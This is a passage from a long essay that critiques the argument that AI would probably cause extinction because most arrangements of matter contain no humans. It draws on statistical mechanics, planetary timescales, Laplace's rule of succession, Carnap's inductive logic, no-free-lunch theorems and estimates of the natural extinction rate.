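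The black-hole figures are less certain than the others. Pinochet and Sonnino note that physicists still debate whether a black hole's entropy counts real microstates. Mottola doubts that it does, partly because the formula doesn't depend on how many kinds of particle exist, whereas a count of microstates normally would. Even if the black-hole figures are wrong, the typical configuration still contains no people, because it is some other mixture of dense matter, hot gas and radiation.

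### Choices behind the count

The row of 100 sites specified several things that the phrase "all configurations of the solar system" leaves unspecified. The row had two ends, so the atoms were confined to a limited space. The site was the smallest unit of position, and no two atoms could share one. Energy was irrelevant because the atoms neither moved nor attracted each other.

For real matter, someone has to choose a boundary and a total energy. Without a boundary, the atoms could be anywhere in infinite space, and probability can't be spread evenly over infinite space for the same reason it can't be spread evenly over an infinite list. Without a fixed total energy, the atoms could have any speed, which causes the same problem.

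Gravity adds another difficulty because the number of configurations can grow without limit even when the total energy is fixed. Padmanabhan (2008) explains why in *Statistical mechanics of gravitating systems*. As two point-like particles move closer together, gravity releases more and more energy. If the other particles receive that energy, they can move at ever higher speeds, which increases the number of possible configurations. This number has a maximum only if particles have a shortest possible distance between them and a wall encloses the system. Under those conditions, the typical state is a dense core surrounded by hot gas that bounces off the wall. *Gravitational phase transitions with an exclusion constraint in position space* (2013) also treats the enclosing box as artificial but necessary for a rigorous theory of self-gravitating systems.

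The last choice is a cell size. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many exact configurations, and we can only count them by grouping them into small cells. Planck's constant provides a natural size for cells in position and momentum (mass times velocity). If all the cells are equal, their size cancels out when we divide one count by another. But cells of equal size in position and energy would weight the same motions differently from cells of equal size in position and momentum, so choosing which variables define the cells is again choosing a base measure.

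Some dispute that these choices are enough. *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2020) argues that gravitating systems have no genuine equilibrium, and that without one their macrostates and entropies are undefined. Wallace also holds that systems dominated by gravity never reach equilibrium, except perhaps black holes, but sees no obstacle in principle to calculating the entropy of a fixed region in the usual way. Humans are absent from nearly all arrangements in every workable version of the count, so the dispute mainly affects what the solar system would contain instead, which could be thin gas, a core with a halo, or a black hole.

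### What else the even spread rules out

The five steps used for a person work for any solid or liquid object. Solids and liquids have tens of billions of times as many atoms per cubic metre as the scattered gas, so the exponent is always roughly ten times the number of atoms.

| Object | Atoms | Chance that this many atoms are packed together |
|---|---|---|
| A one-gram paperclip | 1 × 10^22 | 1 in 10^(1 × 10^23) |
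| A kilogram of silicon chips | 2 × 10^25 | 1 in 10^(2 × 10^26) |
| A person | 7 × 10^27 | 1 in 10^(7 × 10^28) |
| The Earth | 1.3 × 10^50 | 1 in 10^(1.3 × 10^51) |

Just before the remark about molecules, Yudkowsky listed things an AI might fill the future with, such as paperclips, staples or tiny spirals. An even spread over configurations gives all of these a negligible probability. If every atom in the solar system were part of a paperclip, the exponent would be about 10^58, even without requiring the right metal. The survival of one person, with an exponent of 7 × 10^28, is vastly more probable. So anyone who held this prior would have to reject Yudkowsky's scenarios even more firmly than they reject survival.

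Anyone who treats every arrangement as equally likely would also have to conclude that AI will almost certainly not exist. A computer needs chips, and almost all arrangements lack them, so nearly all the probability of extinction falls on arrangements that contain no machines. To measure the danger of AI, we would compare the chance of extinction if someone builds a superintelligence with the chance if nobody does. If every arrangement is equally likely, both chances are 1 to more decimal places than anyone could write down, because a random arrangement of atoms almost never includes humans, not because something kills them. The answer would have been the same in 1900, and it would be the same for a cloud of gas with the Sun's mass that had never had a planet.

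If every arrangement of the solar system had been equally likely, the chance of Earth existing today would have been about 1 in 10^(10^51).

A defender could answer that improbable things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely unlikely, and an unremarkable order gives us no reason to doubt that the deck was shuffled. But if the deck is sorted by suit and rank, we conclude that nobody shuffled it, because a fresh deck from the factory explains that order far better. Similarly, gravity, chemistry and evolution, working over billions of years from a much more orderly start, make a planet with living things on it enormously more likely than random scattering does.

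Physicists met a version of this problem in 1896, when, as Carroll recounts, Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium and that our part of it might be a rare chance departure into order. Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931. Small departures are far more common than large ones, so a universe that produced mathematical physicists by chance should be as disorganised as it can be while still containing them. Richard Feynman gave first-year students a way to test the idea. If the order around us were an accident, we should find disorder whenever we looked at a part of the world for the first time. We keep finding more order, and Feynman concluded that it is left over from an earlier, more orderly time.

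Treating every arrangement of the solar system as equally likely fails Feynman's test. In the version with a black hole, each additional person requires about as large a reduction in entropy as the first. Someone who knew only that they existed should therefore bet at odds of 10^(3 × 10^48) to 1 against ever meeting anyone else.

Memories don't help, because they are part of the present configuration too. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) explains the reasoning while rejecting the idea that we are chance fluctuations. If all microstates are equally probable, a past with very low entropy is even less likely than the present, so it is more likely that our records of such a past arose by accident than that they are accurate. Carroll objects that nobody can consistently believe this. Our reasons for accepting the physics are themselves memories and records, so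 if the theory implies that they are accidents, we no longer have reason to believe it. The estimate above has the same problem. We know the mass of the Sun, the distance to Neptune and the number of atoms in a body only from records, and we would have no reason to trust any of them if all configurations were equally probable.

A defender's best option is to assign equal probabilities only to future arrangements and accept the present as we find it. This avoids the problem with memories, though it also makes it hard to learn from experience. It still treats the solar system like the balls in a lottery machine, and because the calculation contains no date, it gives the same probability of extinction for tomorrow morning as for the year 3000.

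## A gas in a box: where equal probability for configurations works

For an isolated system at equilibrium, physicists assign the same probability to every configuration that has the system's total energy. Nothing enters or leaves such a system, and its large-scale properties, such as pressure and temperature, have stopped changing. This assumption, called the postulate of equal a priori probabilities, works extremely well, and it is the best precedent for treating every arrangement of the solar system as equally likely.

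The postulate can be used to predict how air thins with height. In a tall column of still air at a single temperature T, lifting a molecule of mass m to height h takes energy mgh, where g is the strength of gravity. The rest of the air supplies that energy, which lowers its entropy by mgh/T and so multiplies its number of configurations by e^(−mgh/kT). Since all configurations of the whole column are equally probable, the chance of finding the molecule at height h is proportional to that factor. For nitrogen at 300 kelvin, the density should halve every 6.3 kilometres. The real atmosphere is about half as dense at that height as at sea level, even though its temperature isn't uniform.

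### Why the postulate might be true

Physicists agree far more about these predictions than about why they succeed. *Quantum Thermodynamics and Canonical Typicality*, a set of lectures from 2017, describes the foundations of the subject as still strongly debated.

One argument starts from Liouville's theorem, which states that a set of configurations keeps the same volume as it follows the laws of motion, though its shape may change. For example, identical pucks sliding without friction along a track, with starting positions between 0 and 1 metre and speeds between 1 and 2 metres a second, fill a square on a graph of position against speed. Ten seconds later the slowest pucks are between 10 and 11 metres along and the fastest between 20 and 21, so the square has become a long slanted strip with the same area. An even spread over position and momentum therefore stays even. An even spread over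 position and energy may not stay even once forces act, which is a good reason to prefer the first base measure. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) derives the same base measure from the premises that entropy measures information and that the motion loses none.

But Liouville's theorem doesn't show that a system ever reaches an even spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), a distribution that is changing can never become constant. The usual answer is to ignore detail too fine to measure. The strip may become so long and finely folded that it seems to fill the whole space at any resolution we can measure, but whether and how soon that happens depends on the system.

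A second argument goes back to Boltzmann, who interpreted the probability of a state as the fraction of time a system spends in it. A system is ergodic if, over infinite time and from almost any starting point, it spends time in each region of its space of possible states in proportion to the region's volume. Many systems are not ergodic. The molecules of a solid vibrate around fixed positions and never reach most of the arrangements that are possible in principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even the ideal gas, the standard textbook example, is not ergodic. Knowing the fraction of infinite time a system spends in a state also tells us very little about its state on a particular day.

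According to the typicality argument, equilibrium configurations usually outnumber all others so heavily that a system starting anywhere else should soon reach one. This is the closest of the physicists' arguments to Yudkowsky's remark, and critics object that it ignores how the system moves. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, distinguishes three versions of the argument and rejects two of them for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly points out that defining equilibrium by counting configurations would pick out an equilibrium state even in a world where nothing ever moved.

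It is also unclear whether the measure used to count configurations gives probabilities. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) uses it mainly to make the word "most" precise, so saying that a set has measure 1/3 has no meaning as a probability. On that reading, "most configurations contain no humans" is a fact about the space of configurations, and someone still has to explain why it should guide a forecast.

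The physicist Edwin Jaynes instead treated statistical mechanics as a form of inference in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). He argued that the maximum-entropy distribution is the best estimate for someone with only the given information, whether or not experiments agree with it. The main objection is that gases spread and kettles boil because of what their molecules do, regardless of what anyone knows. Also, if the motion conserves some quantity besides energy, Jaynes's distribution can give probability to configurations the system cannot reach.

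Jaynes's version comes closest to describing a person who is "very unsure", but it doesn't support treating every arrangement of the solar system as equally likely. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* explains that anyone who isn't totally ignorant should use "all and only the information available". Someone who knows only the volume and energy of a flask of gas has little other information to use, but someone who lives on the Earth knows that it exists and should take that into account.

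### Half a box of nitrogen

Suppose a container consists of two 10-centimetre cubes with a barrier between them. The left cube holds a litre of nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, about 2.4 × 10^22 molecules, and the right cube is empty. Someone removes the barrier. Where will the gas be after a microsecond, and after an hour?

The first step of the calculation is to spread probability evenly over the configurations compatible with the present macrostate, meaning those with the correct total energy and all the gas on the left. This is the "statistical postulate" in the philosopher David Albert's approach. If X is the set of configurations in the macrostate and A is a part of it, the probability of A is the volume of A divided by the volume of X. The second step is to apply the laws of motion to every configuration and see what share ends up in each later macrostate.

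Nitrogen molecules at this temperature have an average speed of about 475 metres a second, so even a fast one covers only a millimetre or two in a microsecond. Some are heading away from the opening and most of the others travel at a slant, so the gas crosses at roughly a quarter of the average speed. In a microsecond, the gas that crosses would fill a slice about 0.12 millimetres thick, which is one molecule in 800. Nearly all the gas should therefore still be on the left. Anyone who instead assigned equal probability to every configuration at that moment would expect half the gas to be on the right, and would give the actual result a chance of about 1 in 10^(7 × 10^21).

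An hour is long enough for the gas to settle. Pressure waves cross the container in under a millisecond, and temperature differences fade within minutes. Each half should then contain half the molecules, to within a few parts in 10^11. The even spread gives the same answer with much less work, because by then the starting position has practically no effect on anything we can measure.

*Inferential vs. Dynamical Conceptions of Physics* (2013) limits the even spread to "an isolated system left to its own devices for the equilibration timescale". If nobody removes the barrier, the forecast is that all the gas will still be on the left after an hour, or after a year. The arrangements with gas on both sides are just as numerous as before, but the molecules can't reach them.

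*Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas* (2021) describes a computer simulation in which ten million particles start in the left half of a box and entropy rises as they spread. At any moment, sorting the particles into finer ranges of velocity gives a lower entropy. How close a gas is to equilibrium therefore depends partly on how finely its particles are sorted, but under any reasonable sorting, a microsecond is too short for the litre of nitrogen to reach equilibrium.

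Counting configurations is only part of forecasting a system that starts far from equilibrium. *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* (2008) says the claim that nearly all configurations in a low-entropy macrostate head towards equilibrium "cries out for justification". It also quotes a remark that mechanics, not probability, determines what follows an improbable state.

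### How long the solar system takes to relax

We can take the same two steps for the solar system, first spreading probability evenly over the configurations compatible with everything we know about it today, then applying the laws of motion. In nearly all of those configurations, the Earth is still in its orbit tomorrow morning and people are still living on it.

Over a century the answer is much less clear, because small differences in the starting configuration can affect which viruses evolve and whether a war breaks out. Albert thinks his approach assigns a probability to statements in every science, so in principle it assigns one to human extinction by 2100. Nobody can calculate that probability, so in practice we have to use rougher models of diseases, wars and machines, which may not give a reassuring answer. His approach only rules out getting the answer by counting the configurations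 of 2100 as though the solar system had already reached equilibrium.

The planets' orbits are chaotic, so tiny errors in a forecast grow. Zink, Batygin and Adams (2020), in *The Great Inequality and the Dynamical Disintegration of the Outer Solar System*, give a characteristic time for this growth of about 5 million years for the inner planets and 10 million for the outer ones. Forecasts much further ahead can only be statistical, but they still make some arrangements far more probable than others. Even Mercury's orbit, the least secure, has only about a 1% chance of becoming unstable before the Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core.

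The Sun changes slowly. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, put its age at 4.58 billion years and calculate that it will become 10% brighter over the next billion years. It will start to swell into a red giant at an age of about 10 billion years. Roughly 7.6 billion years from now, it will reach 256 times its present radius and swallow the Earth, which will have lost its liquid water long before.

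Estimates of how long the giant planets will stay in orbit have fallen greatly. An older calculation found that their orbits would last at least 10^18 years if nothing outside the solar system disturbed them. Zink and colleagues ran ten simulations that included passing stars and the Sun's loss of mass, and found that the last planet escapes after about 100 billion years. Batygin, Fuller and Adams (2026), in *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss*, argue that the dying Sun throws off its gas in lumps, each of which gives the Sun a small kick. With lumps of the size they favour, about 40% of their simulated systems break up or scatter violently before the Sun becomes a white dwarf, the small dense remnant of a star. About 90% do so within 3 billion years. With much smaller lumps, most of the simulated systems survive.

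Even a planet flung into interstellar space keeps its rocks in place. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson examined how long solid matter can last in a cold universe. Atoms in a frozen rock occasionally slip past their neighbours by quantum tunnelling. Dyson estimated the wait as e^S times the period of a natural vibration, where S measures how hard the barrier is to cross. For iron atoms S is about 200, which gives about 10^65 years. On that timescale a rock flows like a liquid. Dyson assumed that protons never decay; if they do, matter could disappear sooner.

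| Change | Approximate time from now | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inner planets' exact positions become unpredictable | Several times 5 million years | Zink and colleagues |
| The Sun becomes 10% brighter | 1 billion years | Schröder and Smith |
| The Sun swallows the Earth | 7.6 billion years | Schröder and Smith |
| Giant planets' orbits break up | 9 billion years | Batygin and colleagues |
| Cold rock flows like a liquid | 10^65 years | Dyson |
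| Nuclear reactions turn ordinary matter into iron | 10^1500 years | Dyson |

The year 3000 is less than a thousand years away. Compared with the time rock takes to flow, that is like far less than a microsecond for the nitrogen. Spreading probability evenly over the solar system's possible arrangements in that year treats it like the nitrogen after an hour. The analogy is inexact because textbook treatments of the expanding gas effectively turn gravity off, as *Gravity, Entropy, and the Second Law* (2026) points out. With gravity on, it is disputed whether the solar system has an equilibrium to relax to.

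### The trouble with yesterday

The two-step method works well for the future but fails badly for the past. Suppose a half-melted ice cube is floating in a glass of lukewarm water. Nearly all the configurations compatible with that description lead to a smaller cube ten minutes later. Reversing the velocity of every molecule in each configuration leaves the glass looking the same, so the reversed configurations belong to the same macrostate and are equally probable. Because the laws of motion work the same way in both directions of time, each reversed configuration's future is the original's past played backwards. The method therefore implies that the cube, which will almost certainly be smaller in ten minutes, was also almost certainly smaller ten minutes ago and grew by itself out of lukewarm water.

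If we treat every configuration compatible with a half-melted ice cube as equally likely, we must conclude that the cube was probably smaller in the past, which nobody believes. Albert's remedy is the "past hypothesis", the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, which cosmology will have to identify. We then keep only the present configurations that could have developed from that macrostate and spread probability evenly over them. Most of these have a larger ice cube in the past and a smaller one in the future, provided that the rare configurations in which entropy later falls are scattered thinly among the rest.

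This is standard but not settled. According to *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), the direction of time can't come from the fundamental laws alone, since they are symmetric in time, so the usual explanation adds a special starting condition. The philosopher John Earman argued that the past hypothesis is "not even false", because the entropy in question has no clear definition in cosmologies based on general relativity. Another option is to start from the moment someone prepared the system, such as by putting the nitrogen in the left cube. Albert rejects this because it isn't clear why the even spread should hold for a freshly prepared system.

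Either way, the forecaster needs evidence about history. Assigning equal probability to every configuration that fits how things look today isn't enough, and the solar-system prior uses even less information than that.

Leaving history out also leads to Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes these as matter that chance has briefly arranged exactly like a human brain, complete with false memories. A system that stays at equilibrium long enough will produce almost anything by chance. Carroll estimates that a brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and that one would take roughly 10^(10^66) years to form in the cold, nearly empty space of the far future. If the universe lasts much longer than that and keeps fluctuating, such brains will vastly outnumber people who evolved.

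Looking at the sky twice doesn't prove that one isn't a Boltzmann brain. Carroll imagines a scientist who points a radio telescope at the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second and looks again. The radiation is still there, whereas a chance fluctuation should have vanished. But in a universe of fluctuations, most observers who remember looking twice are themselves fluctuations with a false memory of the first look. Since theories that predict such a universe undermine the evidence for them, Carroll would give them a prior of zero or close to it.

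Page (2017) thinks ordinary conditioning is enough (*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*). Most randomly assembled brains would have jumbled experiences, so a theory that predicts a great many of them gives a low probability to experiences as orderly as ours. This works if we compare theories by how well they predict what we observe. It doesn't help someone who has already committed to a single uniform distribution over configurations, because they have no rival theory to switch to.

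### Spreading probability over trajectories

If the mistake is to ignore how one configuration leads to another, a natural fix is to assign probabilities to whole trajectories. Jaynes proposed this too and called it maximum caliber. The method considers all the distributions over trajectories that fit what is known about the motion, such as an average rate of flow, and chooses the one with the highest entropy.

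*Maximum Caliber* (2017) gives a general form that also includes a reference distribution q over trajectories. If p is the probability of each trajectory, the quantity to maximise is

−Σ p log(p/q).

So we must again choose a base measure, this time over trajectories. *Minimal constraints for Maximum Caliber analysis of dissipative steady state systems* (2019) adds that the method begins with a model of which trajectories are accessible.

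A system with two states, A and B, starts in A and can switch at each step. If we know nothing else and weight all 1,024 possible ten-step trajectories equally, the chance of finding the system in A at the end is 50%. If we also know that it switches once every hundred steps on average, the maximum-caliber distribution gives each step an independent 1% chance of a switch. The chance of finding the system in A is then 91% after ten steps and 50% after a thousand. As with the nitrogen, the starting state matters only at first, and the switching rate determines for how long.

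Human extinction is different because it is irreversible. If A means that humans are alive and B that they are extinct, only 11 ten-step trajectories are possible. Humans survive throughout in one and die out at some step in each of the other ten. If all 11 are equally likely, the chance of survival is 1 in 11. That is the chance of surviving a century if each step is a decade. With one-year steps, the same century has 101 trajectories and the chance falls to 1 in 101, although the danger is the same. A measured yearly risk would remove this dependence on step length, but maximum caliber can't supply one.

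The method has a good record in physics, where people can measure the rates. Hazoglou, Walther and colleagues (2015) show in *Maximum caliber is a general variational principle for nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* that it reproduces several established results about systems near equilibrium, including the Onsager relations, which link flows such as those of heat and electric charge. They also extend some of these results to systems far from equilibrium, and note that the method isn't restricted to physical matter. But *The foundations of statistical physics* (2023) stresses that the user must supply the right constraints, and that a model goes wrong if it leaves out a relevant one.

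### When somebody rearranges the matter

A defender of Yudkowsky's remark can reply that these relaxation times apply only to matter that nobody is moving around. A mining company can remove in a few years a hill that would take millions of years to erode. A superintelligence with good enough machines might take the Earth apart long before the Sun does, which would make the slow drift of the planets irrelevant.

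Dyson would have accepted the first part of this. His timescales describe a universe without life, and he thought it impossible to work out the distant future in detail without considering intelligence. But intelligence can also keep things as they are. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) considers how a civilisation might save the Earth from the swollen Sun, and estimates that one scheme would only just work, with a smaller safety margin than is desirable.

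Suppose someone with a pump stands beside the container of nitrogen. An hour from now the gas might be spread evenly, back on the left, or in a cylinder in another room. To predict which, we would need to know what the person wants and whether the pump works. Counting the arrangements that put the gas in each place wouldn't help, because pumping doesn't make every arrangement equally likely.

The same goes for an AI that can take planets apart. An argument that it would leave no humans alive needs evidence that people will build such a system, that it will be able to overcome resistance, and that what it does with the matter will leave no room for us. These claims about causes could be true even though equal probability for every configuration is a bad prior.

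## Urns and coin sequences: why an even spread over histories cannot learn

Someone who gives every complete history the same probability cannot learn from experience. Their forecast for the next event stays the same whatever has happened so far. An urn of coloured balls shows why.

### Ten white balls

A very large urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws ten balls, and all of them are white. How likely is the eleventh to be white?

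Eleven draws of a white or black ball can come out in 2^11, or 2,048, ways, and a person with no reason to prefer any of these sequences might give each a probability of 1/2,048. Ten white draws rule out all but two: eleven whites, and ten whites followed by a black. These two were equally probable before the draws and still are, so the chance of another white ball is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 after a million white balls, because whatever has been drawn so far, the sequences in which the next ball is white or black are equally probable.

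Another way is to treat every proportion of white balls, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Call the proportion p. Imagine that p is a random number between 0 and 1, that each ball carries a random number of its own, and that a ball is white if its number is below p. After ten draws we have eleven random numbers, p and the ten on the balls, and they cut the line from 0 to 1 into twelve gaps. The number on the next ball is equally likely to fall in any gap, since it has the same chance of being the smallest of the twelve numbers, the second smallest, and so on. All ten balls were white, so p is the largest number so far and eleven of the twelve gaps lie below it. The chance of another white ball is therefore 11/12. Calculus gives the same result:

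∫p^11 dp / ∫p^10 dp = (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The argument about gaps applies to any record of draws. If s of the first n balls are white, the chance that the next one is white is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

| Draws so far, all white | Chance of white if sequences are equal | Chance of white if proportions are equal |
|---|---|---|
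| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 1,001/1,002 |

The columns differ because the draws in the second calculation all depend on the same unknown p. Each white ball is evidence that p is high, and a high p makes white more likely on the next draw. When all sequences are equally likely, earlier draws don't change the probability of white on the next one.

An even spread over sequences is what we would use for tosses of a coin we knew to be fair. As with the hundred coins, it makes a roughly equal mix almost certain in a long run of draws, so a person who meant to assume nothing about the urn ends up with a very firm opinion. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) cites the philosopher Gerhard Schurz for a stronger result. An even spread over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to sequences that are half white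 in the long run and that no computer program could generate. Schurz concludes that people who adopt this prior are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

It is sometimes right to treat past results as irrelevant to future ones. A gambler who knows that a roulette wheel is fair should ignore the last ten spins. But this depends on knowledge of the wheel, and the person with the urn has no comparable knowledge.

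### From Laplace to Jaynes

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the Sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

In 1854 the English logician George Boole worked through the same problem with a different prior. He represented each sunrise by a white ball from a bag of infinitely many balls, and treated every assignment of colours to the balls as equally probable. The chance that the next ball is white is then 1/2 however many white balls have come out, so "past experience does not in this case affect future expectation". Boole used this prior only to show that two ways of distributing ignorance equally can give conflicting answers, and he concluded that probability theory can't choose between them.

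Keynes was in a more awkward position, because he thought the principle of indifference, properly stated, favours the version that cannot learn. He discussed an example from von Kries in which two cards from different packs lie face down, and one is turned over and is black. The other card has a 1/2 chance of being black if the four combinations of colours are equally likely, but a 2/3 chance if zero, one and two black cards are equally likely. Keynes accepted the first answer, which is clearly right for two ordinary packs.

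Keynes also attacked the rule of succession itself. Under the rule, an event that has had one chance to happen, and did not, has a 1/3 probability of happening next time. Four such events can be mutually exclusive, but their probabilities would then add up to 4/3, which is impossible. When the statistician Karl Pearson used the rule to predict disease rates from a sample of 100 people, Keynes called the rule "so foolish a theorem that to entertain it is discreditable".

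Another of his objections is weaker. The objection is that the rule gives two white balls in a row a chance of 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, although its derivation treats the draws as independent, which seems to require 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. But the draws are independent only for someone who knows p. If you don't know p, the first ball is evidence about the second, and you couldn't learn anything from the draws if it weren't.

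Keynes rejected the rule, so he needed another basis for learning from experience. He suggested assuming that the world's variety is limited, so that when two things occur together there is some reason to suspect a common cause. This assumption is a substantial claim about the world, and it doesn't follow from indifference between alternatives.

Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, defined probability by counting possibilities. The book describes the world with elementary propositions, simple statements whose truth doesn't depend on one another. The probability of B given A is the share of the possibilities where A is true in which B is also true. Any elementary proposition therefore has a probability of 1/2 given any other. If statements like "the first ball is white" were elementary propositions, the eleventh ball would still have a probability of 1/2 of being white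 after ten white balls. Wittgenstein's own urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, so the problem doesn't arise there. He would probably not have minded it, since he thought that induction has only a psychological basis and that we do not know whether the Sun will rise tomorrow.

Wittgenstein wrote only a few pages on probability, but Cuffaro, in *Wittgenstein on Prior Probabilities*, considers them highly influential on later logical theories. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap produced the most developed of those theories, and in 1950 he compared two probability measures. One assigns equal probability to every state description, which gives the colour of each ball. The other assigns equal probability to every structure description, which gives only the number of balls of each colour, and then divides that probability equally among the state descriptions that fit it.

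Eleven draws have 2,048 state descriptions but only 12 structure descriptions, one for each possible number of white balls. Carnap's second measure assigns each structure a probability of 1/12 and divides it equally among the sequences that fit. Only one sequence has eleven whites, so its probability is the full 1/12. Eleven sequences have ten whites and one black, so each has a probability of 1/132, including the one in which the black comes last. After ten whites, the odds that the next ball is white are therefore 1/12 to 1/132, or 11 to 1, as in Laplace's rule.

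Carnap rejected the first measure. In a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he said that adopting it amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". In 1950 he preferred the second measure.

Two years later he placed both on a single scale. For two colours, the chance of white after s whites in n draws is

(s + λ/2)/(n + λ),

where λ measures how slowly a person learns. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and as λ grows without limit the answer approaches 1/2 for any record. Setting it to 0 makes the chance equal to the observed frequency, so ten white balls would make an eleventh certain. The formula doesn't say which λ to use. The list of colours matters too: if the balls might be white, black or red, the measure based on structure descriptions gives 11/13 instead of 11/12.

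Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published in 2003 after his death, helps to explain why Keynes's argument for the finest description leads to a prior that cannot learn. Jaynes imagines monkeys filling an urn with red and white balls, each with the same known chance of being red, independently of the others. If we then draw balls without replacing them, we learn nothing from their colours about the balls still inside. When each colour has a chance of 1/2, this prior is the even spread over sequences, and Jaynes presents it as knowledge of how the monkeys filled the urn.

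Jaynes also defended Laplace, complaining that critics quote his odds on the sunrise but leave out his sentence about understanding the days and seasons. Jaynes thought the rule of succession suits someone who knows only that both results are possible and that the same mechanism operates every time. Hardly anyone is in that position about the Sun or human survival.

### Seventy-three million days

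Suppose we replace the balls with configurations of the solar system, one for each day, and treat every sequence of configurations as equally likely. Whatever happened in the past, each configuration then comes next in the same number of sequences, so all are equally likely tomorrow. The chance of finding humans alive tomorrow is therefore the share of configurations that contain living humans, roughly 1 in 10^(10^29) by the earlier estimate.

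Our species is at least 200,000 years old, which is about 73 million days. On each of those days, someone using this prior would have predicted that humans would be gone by the next day, and would have been wrong every time. The prior assigns the whole record a probability of about 1 in 10^(5 × 10^36). None of these failures would reduce the person's confidence in the next prediction.

If we record only whether humans are alive each day, the chance that they will be alive tomorrow rises to 1/2, as in Boole's sunrise example, but 73 million days of survival still do not change that chance.

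Yudkowsky was talking about future configurations and didn't mention sequences. But if every configuration is equally likely each day, whatever the previous day's was, then every sequence is equally likely. We can avoid this result only if tomorrow's probabilities depend on today's configuration, and then they are no longer even.

A very small change to the prior fixes the problem. Suppose someone gives a probability of one in 10^100 to the hypothesis that humans, once present, nearly always survive the night, and spreads the rest evenly over sequences. The next morning, people are still around. The persistence hypothesis made this almost certain, while the even spread gave it a chance of about 1 in 10^(7 × 10^28). After a single day, the persistence hypothesis is more probable by a factor so large that the original 10^100 hardly matters. So a person can keep the even spread through 73 million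 failures only by giving no probability at all to any alternative, which fits poorly with a claim to be very unsure.

### No free lunch

The same counting appears in machine learning as the no-free-lunch theorems, which segyges used against arguments that count possibilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorems with three days of breakfast. Each morning, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible learners, where a learner is a rule for turning past results into predictions.

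All 128 learners do equally well on average. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is because, for any learner, each of the 8 patterns of right and wrong predictions, such as right, wrong, right, matches exactly one of the 8 histories. The learner's first prediction and whether it was right determine what happened on the first day. That determines its second prediction, and so on. If all histories are equally likely, every learner is therefore wrong half the time on average, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever has happened most often.

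Another version concerns classification. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of labelling them as tasty or not. If a learner has seen the labels of six kinds, four labellings of the other two remain possible. Whatever it predicts for those two, both predictions are right in one labelling, only one is right in two labellings, and neither is right in the fourth. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result that, on average over all possible distributions, no classifier does better on the test set than random guessing.

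Cross-validation tests several learning methods on data kept back from training and chooses the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation runs the same tests but chooses the one that does worst. David Wolpert, who proved the original No Free Lunch theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that an even average over all problems gives no reason to prefer one procedure to the other, provided that we measure errors only on cases outside the training data.

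The standard reply, which segyges gave, is that real problems don't come from an even spread over all possible problems. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) ask whether someone who has seen only black ravens should think the next one is just as likely to be white, or half black and half white. They call the assumption behind the theorems misguided because the world is full of structure that learners can use. They instead give more weight to simple hypotheses.

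This reply is right about learning in practice, but it is circular. Our evidence that the world has structure comes from the past, so using it to justify predictions about the future relies on the kind of inference we are trying to justify. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge this problem, which David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century.

Wolpert says that we shouldn't read the theorems as advocating an even spread over problems, but that showing the real spread to be uneven isn't enough to justify a particular learner. A learner's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets, and an uneven spread could just as well favour a different learner. If we average evenly over all possible spreads, all learners again perform equally well.

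Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this second average needs justifying as much as the first. They think Wolpert has to defend the assumption of evenness and hasn't done so. They keep a weaker result that doesn't require the assumption, which is that any fixed rule for going from data to predictions fails in some situations where another rule succeeds. Many standard methods also take as input a model containing the user's assumptions about the problem, and we can justify these methods relative to that model.

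For the solar system, rejecting the even spread over histories therefore does not establish Patel's default that things stay as they are. Establishing that default requires further assumptions, which for some causes of extinction are reasonable enough to give useful numbers.

### The natural extinction rate

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's survival so far to bound the risk from all natural causes together, including any nobody has thought of. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which approximates the fossil record of many groups of species well, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so our survival is strong evidence that the rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year,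 the chance of lasting that long would be 1 in 10.

A longer record gives a tighter limit:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long | Yearly risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
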